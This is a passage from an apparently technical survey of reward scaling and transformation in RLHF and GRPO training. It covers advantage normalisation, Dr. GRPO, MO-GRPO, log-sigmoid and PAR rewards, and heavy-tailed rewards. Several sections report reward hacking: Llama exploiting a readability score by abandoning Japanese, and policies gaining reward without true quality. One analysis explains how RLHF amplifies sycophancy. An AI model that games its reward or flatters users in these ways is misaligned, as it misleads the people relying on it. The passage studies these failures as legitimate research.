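where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, typically $10^{-8}$. Multiplying every gradient by $c$ multiplies both $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ by $c$, so the step stays the same unless the gradients are about as small as $\epsilon$.

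This works only if $c$ multiplies the whole gradient. If the loss also contains a KL term, a larger reward changes the gradient's direction as well as its length, and Adam can't undo that. $c$ must also stay constant. If engineers switch to a reward model with a larger scale mid-training, Adam's running averages take time to adjust. With the common decay rates of 0.9 for $m$ and 0.999 for $v$, doubling a steady gradient makes the steps 1.8 times their original length after twenty updates and 1.2 times after a thousand.

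Gradient clipping only partly cancels the reward's scale. It shrinks any gradient whose norm exceeds a threshold to that threshold. With a threshold of 1, doubling the reward has no effect on a gradient of norm 3, raises one of norm 0.8 to 1 instead of 1.6, and doubles one of norm 0.4. At a large reward scale, nearly every batch's gradient reaches the threshold, so batches with strong and weak gradients count about equally. At a small scale, the strong ones count for more. Applying Adam after clipping doesn't restore the gradients' original relative sizes.

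PPO's value function is also sensitive to scale. Suppose the rewards for responses A, B and C double from (2, 1, 0) to (4, 2, 0), but the value function still predicts the old average of 1. The advantages are then 3, 1 and −1 instead of 2, 0 and −2, so the update raises the probability of B as well as A. Many PPO implementations standardise advantages over the whole batch, which corrects this if every prompt's advantages are off by the same amount.

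### How GRPO removes the scale

GRPO removes the scale before the rewards reach the optimiser. For each prompt it draws a group of $G$ responses from the current policy and scores them. It subtracts the group's mean $\mu$ from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{(r_1 - \mu)^2 + \dots + (r_G - \mu)^2}{G}.$$

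Every token of response $i$ then receives the advantage $\hat A_i$. If all the rewards are equal, all the advantages are zero.

The proof of invariance takes one line. Replace each reward $r_i$ with $c\,r_i + b$, where $c > 0$. The mean becomes $c\mu + b$ and the standard deviation becomes $c\sigma$, so

$$\hat A_i' = \frac{(c\,r_i + b) - (c\,\mu + b)}{c\,\sigma} = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma} = \hat A_i.$$

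Changing the gaps by anything other than a common factor does change the advantages. For a group that contains A, B and C once each, they are:

| Rewards of A, B, C | Advantages |
|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| (12, 11, 10) | 1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| (4, 2, 0) | 1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| (2, 1.9, 0) | 0.76, 0.65, −1.41 |
| (2, 0.1, 0) | 1.41, −0.65, −0.76 |

All five rewards rank the responses in the same order, but GRPO makes B more likely under (2, 1.9, 0) and less likely under (2, 0.1, 0). GRPO is invariant under affine equivalence but not order equivalence.

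In *SetGRPO*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) checked the invariance on groups of eight responses from language-model training. They froze the responses and the policy, transformed the rewards in several ways (for example, multiplying by 3 and subtracting 2), and compared the resulting updates. The cosine similarity between the original and transformed updates was between 0.9995 and 1.0000, where 1 means the same direction. They attribute the remaining differences to numerical error. They didn't repeat full training runs with transformed rewards, though the algebra gives little reason to expect the advantages to change.

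There is a small exception because implementations usually add a constant, often 0.0001, to $\sigma$ to avoid dividing by zero. This has no visible effect when $\sigma$ is 1, but it shrinks the advantages by 9% when $\sigma$ is 0.001.

### Small differences at full size

The average squared advantage in a group is 1 however close together the rewards are, unless they are all equal. For example, the rewards (0.02, 0.01, 0) produce the same advantages as (2, 1, 0).

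In *ViRA*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) train models to answer questions about very large photographs by zooming in, where engineers may want to apply a small penalty for each extra zoom. They work out the advantages when all twelve responses in a group are correct and one of them used an extra zoom. That response gets $-\sqrt{11}$, or −3.32, and the others get 0.30 each. The size of the penalty cancels out, so these numbers are the same whether it is 0.1 or 0.000001. A wrong answer in a group where half the answers are right gets only −1, so GRPO penalises the extra zoom more than three times as heavily.

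Near-ties are probably common with learned rewards. A reward gap of 0.01 predicts that labellers prefer the higher-scoring response 50.25% of the time, which is far too close to 50% for ordinary preference data to detect a preference. If all the rewards in a group are this close, GRPO still makes a full-sized update, which may be based on the reward model's noise.

Huang and colleagues studied this kind of noise by having the same AI grader score the same responses twice. Changing one score changed every advantage in its group, because each advantage is calculated from the group's mean and standard deviation. The two sets of scores produced updates that pointed in opposing directions in 12% of the groups that their filtering method rejected and 3.5% of those that it kept.

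The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that dividing by a small standard deviation can make gradients unstable. However, no advantage in a group of size $G$ can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$ in magnitude, which is 2.65 for a group of eight. The greater danger seems to be that an update of normal size points in a meaningless direction.

### Each prompt gets its own scale

Because $\sigma$ differs from group to group, GRPO multiplies the rewards on each prompt by a different factor. This erases any information about how much one prompt matters relative to another. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, removing a medical error was worth 100 and slightly better writing was worth 0.2. If half the responses in each group contain the improvement, the advantages are +1 and −1 on both prompts.

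With a learned reward, this loss may matter less than it seems, because comparisons within prompts never established how reward differences on one prompt compare with those on another. Dividing by $\sigma$ also removes accidental differences in scale, such as those caused by labellers being more careful on some prompts than on others.

Lin and colleagues instead divide all advantages in a batch by one number, their root mean square. This still cancels a factor common to all rewards, but it preserves the ratios between advantages from different prompts. It changes the length of each step but not its direction. In the zoom example, the response with the extra zoom keeps a penalty proportional to the cost.

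### The same pair in a different group

Dividing by $\sigma$ also makes the treatment of two responses depend on which others the policy happened to produce. Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, proves this with four responses whose rewards are 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. In a group that contains only the first two, their advantages are +1 and −1, a difference of 2. In a group of all four, the same two responses get 1.31 and 0.40, a difference of 0.91. (Gaikwad reports 0.89, having rounded the standard deviation.)

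Subtracting the mean changes the sign of the second response's advantage, but only dividing by the standard deviation changes the difference between the first two advantages. Without the division, that difference would be 0.4 in either group. If the fourth reward is −10 instead of −0.2, the division shrinks the difference to 0.09, so one terrible response nearly erases the distinction between two decent ones. In a group of two, the responses always get +1 and −1, however far apart their rewards are.

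Gaikwad concludes that GRPO is not a rewritten form of DPO, in which the strength of preference between two responses depends only on those responses and the prompt. The proof shows that the objectives differ, but not how much the difference matters after averaging over thousands of groups.

### The KL penalty keeps its old scale

GRPO usually adds the KL penalty to the loss as a separate term, so $\sigma$ divides the reward but not the penalty. For large groups, this amounts to training on the original reward with a KL coefficient of $\beta\sigma$. The penalty is therefore weaker on prompts where the responses get similar rewards. It also weakens during training, because $\sigma$ falls as the policy concentrates on a few responses.

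With a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 2$, the standard objective produces A 51% of the time under (2, 1, 0) and 67% under (4, 2, 0). With the same settings and very large groups, GRPO settles at a policy whose probabilities are proportional to $e^{r/(\beta\sigma)}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward under that policy. This policy produces A 57% of the time under both rewards, so the invariance carries over to the final policy.

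With $\beta = 1$, the equation has no solution. As A becomes more likely, $\sigma$ shrinks too quickly for the penalty to balance the reward, and the policy keeps moving towards A until it produces nothing else. Under the standard objective with rewards (2, 1, 0), the policy would stop when the probability of A reached 67%. Real groups are small and training ends early, so a run may not get that far. Still, a $\beta$ chosen for PPO can have a very different effect in GRPO.

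Subtracting the penalty from the reward before standardising avoids this, because $\sigma$ then divides both. The fixed point is the usual optimal policy, but the scale of the reward matters again.

### Whether to drop the division

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose removing both the division by $\sigma$ and GRPO's division of each response's loss by its length. They call the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". Its advantage is $r_i - \mu$, which equals RLOO's advantage times $(G-1)/G$. Adding a constant to the rewards still has no effect, but multiplying them does.

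One objection to dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$ is that it favours very easy and very hard questions. If a right answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and $k$ of $G$ answers are right, then $\sigma = \sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, which is small when nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, concludes that GRPO gives the most weight to these prompts.

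This is true of individual responses but not of the whole update. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, add up the contributions of a group. Write $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ for the average of $\nabla \log \pi$ over the right and the wrong answers. The $k$ right answers each have advantage $(1 - k/G)/\sigma$ and the others have $-(k/G)/\sigma$, so the average update is

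$$\frac{k(G-k)}{G^2\,\sigma}\,\big(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-\big) = \sigma\,\big(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-\big).$$

Without the division, the factor is $\sigma^2$. For groups of eight:

| Right answers | Largest advantage (GRPO) | Factor with division | Factor without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 7 | 2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 or 6 | 1.73 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Evenly split groups have the largest factor with or without the division. The division raises the factor for a group with one or seven right answers from 44% to 66% of the factor for an evenly split group. This is a real change in emphasis, but smaller than one would expect from the individual advantages.

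Whether it is a bias depends on the goal. Training without the division maximises the average success rate $p$, while training with it, and with large groups, maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, a result that Bay and Yearick credit to earlier work. The slope of this function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 at a success rate of 50% and 4.6 at 5%, so an extra percentage point counts more than twice as much at 5% as at 50%. Someone who wants a model to solve hard problems may well prefer this weighting.

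Bay and Yearick's simulation supports this reply. It gives each of 6,000 prompts a single adjustable success probability instead of using a language model. GRPO raised success on the hardest prompts, where Dr. GRPO stalled. They also calculate that, across 215,608 mathematics problems with known success rates, extremely easy or hard problems contribute 24.7% of the gradient with the division and 13.9% without it.

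Small groups weaken the effect of the division. If the policy solves a prompt 5% of the time, all eight answers will be wrong in about two thirds of groups, and those groups contribute nothing. Without the division, the factor for such a prompt is 19% of the factor for a prompt with a 50% success rate. The division raises this to 25% when averaged over groups of eight, and would raise it to 44% with very large groups.

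*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) measured the scale factor $1/\sigma$ in five GRPO runs with groups of eight. Among groups that contributed to training, it averaged 2.84 on the hardest prompts and 2.43 on easy ones, a difference of 17%. With right-or-wrong rewards and groups of this size, $1/\sigma$ always lies between 2 and 3.02. With a learned reward, it has no such upper limit. The reward's standard deviation could be 2 on one prompt and 0.01 on another, so dividing by it may distort RLHF much more than it distorts training on mathematics.

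Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics questions and found that Dr. GRPO kept responses from growing wildly and made wrong answers much shorter. But Dr. GRPO removes both the division by response length and the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, and removing the division by length probably explains most of these results. The experiments therefore don't settle how much the division by standard deviation matters.

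Two other comparisons change only the division by $\sigma$. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to express its uncertainty accurately, and dropping the division raised its scores by 0.06 on average. Lin and colleagues compared GRPO with a version that uses one scale for the whole batch. On their sets of questions, GRPO answered 59.3% correctly and the other version 58.7%. Lin and colleagues used mostly right-or-wrong rewards, where one would expect little difference.

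### Adding several rewards together

Engineers often sum rewards for different qualities, such as a translation's accuracy and readability. Rescaling the total doesn't affect GRPO's updates, but rescaling only one component can.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove that rescaling one component can reverse which response GRPO favours. Let response $a$ score higher on reward $R_1$, let response $b$ score higher on $R_2$, and let the total favour $a$. After multiplying $R_1$ by $a_1$ and $R_2$ by $a_2$, the total favours $b$ whenever

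$$\frac{a_2}{a_1} > \frac{R_1(a) - R_1(b)}{R_2(b) - R_2(a)}.$$

Suppose one translation scores 3 for accuracy and 0 for readability, and another scores 1 for each. If the reward is the sum of the two scores, the first translation wins by 3 to 2. Multiplying the readability scores by 3 makes the second win by 4 to 3, although each scorer still ranks the translations the same way. In a group of these two translations, the GRPO advantages switch from (+1, −1) to (−1, +1). Dropping the division by $\sigma$ doesn't prevent the switch, because the sums are already in the opposite order.

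If nobody sets the scales deliberately, the component with the widest spread dominates the GRPO advantage. For uncorrelated components and large groups, the correlation between a component and the advantage is the component's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. Two components with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage.

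Ichihara and colleagues' remedy, MO-GRPO, standardises each component within the group before adding them. Both correlations are then 0.71, and multiplying either component by a positive number changes nothing. They tested it on translation from English, using BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality, and jReadability, a formula for how easy a Japanese text is to read. GPT-4o-mini compared the results with those of the starting model:

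| Model | Measure | Start | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | BLEURT | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| | jReadability | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| | Win rate | 50% | 66.0% | 68.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen | BLEURT | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| | jReadability | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| | Win rate | 50% | 53.0% | 69.6% | 88.8% |
| Llama | BLEURT | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
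| | jReadability | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| | Win rate | 50% | 35.6% | 42.6% | 68.8% |

GRPO improved readability but reduced quality in all three models. Llama sometimes stopped writing Japanese, since simple English text could score 0.99 for readability. When Llama translated into Chinese, with a different readability measure, the share of its outputs in other languages rose from 14.7% to 68.7% under GRPO and fell to 5.6% under MO-GRPO.

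The Dr. GRPO runs also test the effect of dividing by $\sigma$, because they left out only that step. Counting the Chinese experiments, Dr. GRPO had a higher win rate than GRPO in four of five cases. The KL penalty may explain part of this. In the Japanese test data, the standard deviation of readability within a type of text was between 0.13 and 0.23. If the total reward varies about that much within a group, dividing by $\sigma$ multiplies the reward by roughly five but doesn't change the penalty, so GRPO can move much further from the starting model.

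Other fixes also worked. When Ichihara and colleagues penalised output in the wrong language, Llama's win rate on Chinese rose to 71.5% with GRPO and 74.0% with MO-GRPO. Standardising each reward component with a fixed mean and standard deviation, estimated once from older data, prevented the models from exploiting readability. Ichihara and colleagues infer that giving the components a reasonable relative scale matters more than recomputing that scale for every group. But fixed values need an extra pass over the data and may not suit every kind of text.

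MO-GRPO gives every component equal weight, whatever its original units. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that this is a poor default when one goal matters more than another, as safety may matter more than style, and they suggest adding explicit weights. Standardising each component also enlarges tiny differences. If all the translations in a group are almost equally accurate, accuracy still gets as much weight as readability.

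Equal weight can also stop training from making progress. One instruction-following test combined a reward model that tends to favour long answers with a reward for matching a reference length. Qwen's reward-model score started at 5.55 and ended at 5.51 under MO-GRPO, 5.81 under GRPO and 6.24 under Dr. GRPO. MO-GRPO raised the length score only from 0.42 to 0.44. Ichihara and colleagues think the model should stay near its starting point when the two rewards conflict, but this also means that the training achieved very little.

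## Changing the gaps while keeping the order

Someone who knows only that A is better than B, and B better than C, could write the rewards as (2, 1, 0), (2, 1.9, 0) or (2, 0.1, 0). These rewards agree on every ranking, but under a KL penalty they have different optimal policies. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that produces the three responses equally often, the optima are:

| Rewards | Share of A, B, C | KL divergence from the reference | Average reward if the true rewards are (2, 1, 0) |
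|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 67%, 24%, 9% | 0.27 | 1.58 |
| (2, 1.9, 0) | 49%, 44%, 7% | 0.21 | 1.42 |
| (2, 0.1, 0) | 78%, 12%, 11% | 0.42 | 1.67 |

When B's reward is close to A's, the optimal policy produces both often, because favouring A over B would add KL divergence for very little extra reward. Nearly all the gain comes from producing A if B's reward is instead close to C's.

Changing $\beta$ can undo a change of scale, but not a change in the relative sizes of the gaps. Under (2, 1, 0), the optimal odds of A over B equal the odds of B over C at every $\beta$. Under (2, 1.9, 0), the odds of B over C equal the odds of A over B raised to the 19th power. The two sets of optimal policies overlap only at the extremes, where the policy either stays at the reference or always produces A.

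Changing the type of penalty can have the same effect as changing the gaps. The usual KL penalty averages over the policy's own responses. The forward KL penalty averages $\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}$ over the reference policy's responses, so it mainly discourages the policy from dropping responses that the reference produces. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives a conversion between the two. Training on $r$ with the forward penalty has the same optimum as training with the usual penalty on

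$$\tilde r = -\beta \log (Z^* - r) + \text{constant},$$

where $Z^*$ is a number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to one. This function is strictly increasing and strictly convex, so it keeps the order and stretches the gaps near the top relative to those lower down. For (2, 1, 0) with $\beta = 1$, $Z^*$ is 2.51 and the optimal policy produces A, B and C 65%, 22% and 13% of the time. The usual penalty gives the same policy for rewards of (1.59, 0.51, 0).

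### When only the best response matters

The difference disappears if there is one prompt, no penalty and a policy that can give any response any probability. The best policy then always produces A, under all three rewards. The same is true of many prompts if the policy can choose its response to each one freely. (Training may still take much longer under some rewards than others, since responses with nearly equal rewards produce weak updates.)

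A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so improving one answer can make another worse. Suppose a model can adopt either a style that produces A on one prompt and C on another, or a style that produces B on both. Under (2, 1.9, 0), the second style earns more total reward, 3.8 to 2. Under (2, 0.1, 0), the first earns more, 2 to 0.2. As in the earlier coin toss between A and C, the gaps determine which option is better, even without a KL penalty.

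The same thing happens with rewards for right and wrong answers. On a single prompt, plain REINFORCE and GRPO have the same optimum, a success rate of 100%. Across prompts they differ, because REINFORCE maximises the average success rate $p$, while GRPO maximises roughly the average of $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, as *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) also finds. Suppose a network can reach success rates on two prompts of either 60% and 5%, or 40% and 20%. The first pair scores higher under REINFORCE's objective because its average is higher, but the second scores higher under GRPO's, because its values of $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ sum to 1.15, compared with 1.11 for the first.

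### What a correct ranking guarantees

Getting the order right does guarantee something. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, call a reward $r$ rank-preserving if

$$r_{\text{true}}(y_1) > r_{\text{true}}(y_2) \;\Longrightarrow\; r(y_1) > r(y_2)$$

for every pair of responses. This is slightly looser than order equivalence, because $r$ may break ties in the true reward. They prove that the optimal policy for any such $r$ under a KL penalty has a higher average true reward than the reference policy, for every $\beta > 0$.

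The theorem covers a finite set of responses to a single prompt. It assumes that at least two responses differ in true reward and that the reference policy gives every response nonzero probability.

The proof uses the formula for the optimal policy, which multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}/Z$. Responses with a reward above $\beta \log Z$ gain probability, and those below it lose some. For (2, 1.9, 0) this threshold is 1.61, so A and B gain and C loses. For (2, 0.1, 0) it is 1.15, so only A gains. Since $r$ puts the responses in the same order as the true reward, probability moves from worse responses to better ones, and the average true reward rises.

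How much the average true reward rises depends on the gaps. If the true rewards are (2, 1, 0), the reference policy averages 1. Training on (0.02, 0.01, 0) raises that to only 1.007, while training on (20, 10, 0) raises it to almost 2. In the first table, (2, 0.1, 0) gives a higher average than the true rewards do, but also a higher KL divergence. After subtracting the penalty, the true rewards give 1.31, (2, 0.1, 0) gives 1.26 and (2, 1.9, 0) gives 1.22. So a correct ranking guarantees some improvement over the reference policy, but the resulting policy may be far from the best one.

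The ranking also doesn't determine whether a particular behaviour becomes more common. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses models that agree with a user's mistaken belief. Under a KL penalty, such replies become more common if their average value of $e^{r/\beta}$ is higher than that of replies that correct the mistake. Rare replies with very high rewards can dominate this average. Suppose that the reference policy agrees half the time, that all corrections score 1, and that 99% of agreeing replies score 0 while the other 1% score 8. Corrections have a higher average score (1 versus 0.08), but with $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy agrees with the user 92% of the time. If the top replies score 4 instead of 8, the ranking stays the same, but the optimal policy agrees only 36% of the time.

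Nishimori and colleagues use their theorem to justify training losses that recover only the order. These losses are symmetric, meaning that $\ell(z) + \ell(-z)$ is constant, where $z$ is the reward gap in favour of the labelled winner. If some labels are wrong at random, the best-fitting reward under a symmetric loss still ranks responses correctly, though it doesn't reproduce the true gaps. They tested this on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by replacing DPO's logistic loss with the symmetric sigmoid loss. With 40% of the UltraFeedback labels flipped, the sigmoid loss gave a win rate against reference answers of 60.7%, compared with 55.5% for DPO. With the original labels, the rates were 63.3% and 60.3%. The correct ranking is guaranteed only with unlimited data and errors that are equally likely on every pair, but people probably make more mistakes on close pairs.

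### Which transformation to choose

Any increasing function of the reward keeps the order, so engineers can pick the one that trains the best policy. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) choose a function by first defining the goal of training.

Suppose each response is either good or not, and $P(\text{good} \mid x, y)$ is the probability that response $y$ is good. A natural goal is a policy that samples from the reference policy's good responses. By Bayes' rule, this policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, P(\text{good} \mid x, y)$. Wang and colleagues add an exponent to control how strongly training favours good responses:

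$$\pi_{\text{target}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; P(\text{good} \mid x, y)^{1/\beta}.$$

The optimal policy for a reward $u$ with a KL penalty is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{u/\beta}$. The two match if $u = \log P(\text{good} \mid x, y)$.

It remains to get this probability from a Bradley-Terry reward model. Wang and colleagues count a response as good if a labeller would prefer it to some reference response $y_{\text{ref}}$. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives

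$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x, y_{\text{ref}})\big).$$

They call this the log-sigmoid-centred (LSC) transformation. Adding a constant to all rewards for a prompt normally leaves the optimum unchanged, but a non-linear function would make the gaps between rewards depend on that constant. Subtracting the reference response's reward first is essential because it removes the constant.

The slope of $\log \sigma(z)$ is $1 - \sigma(z)$, the probability that the reference response would win. For responses that score far below the reference response, the slope is close to 1 and the transformation barely changes the gaps between them. For responses that score above it, the gaps shrink quickly. Wang and colleagues compare two responses that beat the reference response 99% and 99.9% of the time. Training on the raw rewards with $\beta = 1$ multiplies the odds of the better response relative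 to the other by about 10, although people would hardly notice the difference and the reward model probably can't measure it reliably. Training on the transformed rewards multiplies those odds by 1.01.

The slope also explains why the transformation shifts training towards prompts where the model's answers score low. Suppose the answers score 2 below the reference response on one prompt and 2 above it on another. The slopes are 0.88 and 0.12, so a small improvement in raw reward counts about seven times as much on the first prompt. Since the model uses the same parameters for both prompts, this weighting can change which improvements it makes.

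In the running example, with B as the reference response, the transformation turns (2, 1, 0) into (−0.31, −0.69, −1.31). The gap between A and B becomes 0.38, and the gap between B and C becomes 0.62. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy produces A, B and C 49%, 33% and 18% of the time. Halving $\beta$ to compensate for the smaller gaps changes this to 62%, 29% and 8%, but the policy still produces B more often than it would with the raw rewards at $\beta = 1$.

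The transformation's effect depends on the choice of reference response. If the reference is too good, every response lies on the straight part of the curve and the transformation does nothing. If it is too poor, the reward levels off before the model has improved much. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations on "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they used the 85th percentile of rewards among the starting model's responses to each training prompt, estimated from 64 samples per prompt.

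The derivation answers the question only for this definition of "good". It also treats the Bradley-Terry gaps as accurate, though their size depends partly on how careful the labellers were and how long the reward model was trained. Doubling the raw rewards makes the curve bend twice as sharply. And the transformation can't recover information that win rates don't contain, such as how much more it matters to correct dangerous medical advice than a spelling mistake.

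### Adding transformed rewards

If labellers judge helpfulness and harmlessness independently for a given prompt and response, adding the two LSC-transformed rewards gives the log-probability that the response is good in both respects. This is because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product.

With raw rewards, however, a very high score on one property can make up for a poor score on another. Wang and colleagues compare a response that beats the reference response 90% of the time on both properties with another that beats it 45% of the time on the first and 99% on the second. Their raw rewards have the same sum, so training doesn't favour either. Their probabilities of being good on both properties are 81% and 45%, so training on the transformed sum multiplies the odds of the balanced response over the other by about 1.8.

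### Testing the log-sigmoid transformation

Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (44,000 and 42,000 comparisons). They used half of each set to train the reward models, which had 220 million parameters. Each run lasted 20,000 steps. Because the transformation also shrinks the rewards, they repeated the runs with many values of $\beta$ to compare policies at equal KL divergence. For helpfulness, $\beta$ ranged from about 0.09 to 0.29 with raw rewards and from 0.02 to 0.14 with transformed ones.

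They measured quality with a larger reward model, which training never optimised against, and with a prompted PaLM 2 model as judge. Policies trained on transformed rewards had higher win rates under both evaluators at every level of KL divergence, and produced fewer responses with very low or very high rewards. The reward models favoured answers written as lists and advice to see a therapist or other professional. Policies trained on raw rewards therefore did both increasingly often, and the transformation greatly reduced both habits.

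For the combined goal, a response counted as a win only if it beat the starting model's median on both properties. The sum of transformed rewards did better than the best of nine weighted sums of raw rewards. It also did better in best-of-n sampling with up to 191 samples. An increasing transformation of a single reward can't change which sample ranks first, so the best-of-n gain must come from how the transformed rewards add up.

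Applying the log-sigmoid without centring made helpfulness worse, while centring alone made no difference. Centring removes exactly the constants added per prompt. Wu and colleagues proved that such constants can change PPO's updates, but removing them in this experiment didn't improve the final trade-off between win rate and KL divergence.

### A curve from economics

Economists often assume that each additional unit of a good is worth less than the one before. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrow this idea from the Inada conditions, a set of assumptions about utility functions. With $\tau$ for the lowest satisfactory reward, their transformation is

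$$u(r) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{(r - \tau + 1)^{1-\gamma} - 1}{1 - \gamma} & \text{if } r > \tau, \\[2mm] k\,(r - \tau) & \text{if } r \le \tau. \end{cases}$$

Here $\gamma$ sets how quickly gains lose value above the threshold, and $k$ sets the penalty below it. At $\gamma = 1$, the function above the threshold becomes $\log(r - \tau + 1)$.

They chose $\tau = 0$, $\gamma = 1$ and $k = 2$ after searching a small grid, and applied the transformation only to harmlessness. A response that scores 3 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness has the same raw sum, 1, as a response that scores 0.5 for each. After the transformation, the first response's sum is −1 and the second's is 0.91.

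A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained this way beat a model trained on the plain sum in 75% of the harmlessness comparisons that didn't end in a tie. Its win rate for helpfulness was 52%. The flattening above the threshold seems to have contributed little, because removing it made harmlessness only slightly worse and helpfulness slightly better. Removing the doubled penalty did more damage, since the model often avoided answering and its helpfulness fell sharply. The baseline gave the two rewards equal weight, so part of the gain may come simply from giving harmlessness more weight.

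### Bounded rewards

The log-sigmoid has an upper limit but no lower one. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* that rewards should have both, and should rise quickly at first and then level off. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), uses $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, the predicted chance that a response beats one from the starting model. By default, they average this over ten responses from that model.

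The slopes show how the two methods differ:

| Raw reward relative to the reference response | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the log-sigmoid | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Slope of the sigmoid | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Both the log-sigmoid and PAR discourage the model from pursuing very high rewards. But the log-sigmoid puts the most weight on the worst responses, while PAR gives them almost none. PAR's slope is steepest at the starting model's reward level, where training begins.

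Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO on UltraFeedback and compared the results after one pass through the data. The win rates below are against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length, with DeepSeek-V3 as judge:

| Reward given to PPO | Win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw reward | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Standardised by running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 1.51 |
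| Clipped to one standard deviation around the mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid, centred | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Most of PAR's lead may come from scale rather than the shape of its curve. At any given moment, standardising and min-max rescaling are both affine, so neither changes the relative gaps between rewards, yet one ended with a win rate of 0.03% and the other with 67%. Min-max rescaling squeezes every reward into a range of 1, which makes a fixed KL penalty much stronger relative to the reward. Fu and colleagues found that raising the penalty's coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate. PAR benefits from the same effect because its slope never exceeds 0.25 and is always below that of the log-sigmoid. Unlike Wang and colleagues, Fu and colleagues didn't compare these methods at equal KL divergence.

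PAR helped less with GRPO, which fits this reading. Fu and colleagues attribute the smaller benefit to GRPO having no value function that large rewards could destabilise. But GRPO also divides out the scale of the rewards, so only the shape of the curve could still have an effect.

PAR prevented collapse on three of four base models. On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, for example, the win rate fell to zero after about 2,600 steps with raw rewards, while training with PAR remained stable. The fourth, a Qwen model, didn't collapse with either reward. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR barely improves the best checkpoint of a run. Its main benefit is keeping the policy good for longer, so engineers don't need to stop training at exactly the right time.

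### Powers and heavy tails

An order-preserving function can also widen the gaps between the highest rewards. Raising rewards of 2, 1 and 0 to the eighth power gives 256, 1 and 0. If rewards follow a standard normal distribution, about one response in 30,000 scores above 4, and the eighth power raises that score to more than 65,536.

A distribution has a heavy (right) tail if the chance of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$ as $t$ grows. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the reference policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, a KL penalty can't bound the average reward, because a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence from the reference arbitrarily close to zero.

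To construct it, pick a high threshold $t$ and raise the probability of responses that score above $t$ to $1/t$. The average reward rises by roughly 1, however high the threshold. The KL divergence is about $1/t$ times the logarithm of how much more common these responses have become. With a heavy tail, they weren't very rare to begin with, so the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$:

| Threshold | New probability of exceeding it | KL divergence, heavy tail $e^{-\sqrt{t}}$ | KL divergence, exponential tail $e^{-t}$ |
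|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.044 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.0090 | 1.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0010 | 1.00 |

Suppose the reward is true quality plus an error, and only the error has a heavy tail. A policy can then earn a very large reward while the true quality of its responses stays near that of the reference policy. If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the optimal policy's responses grows without bound as $\beta$ approaches zero.

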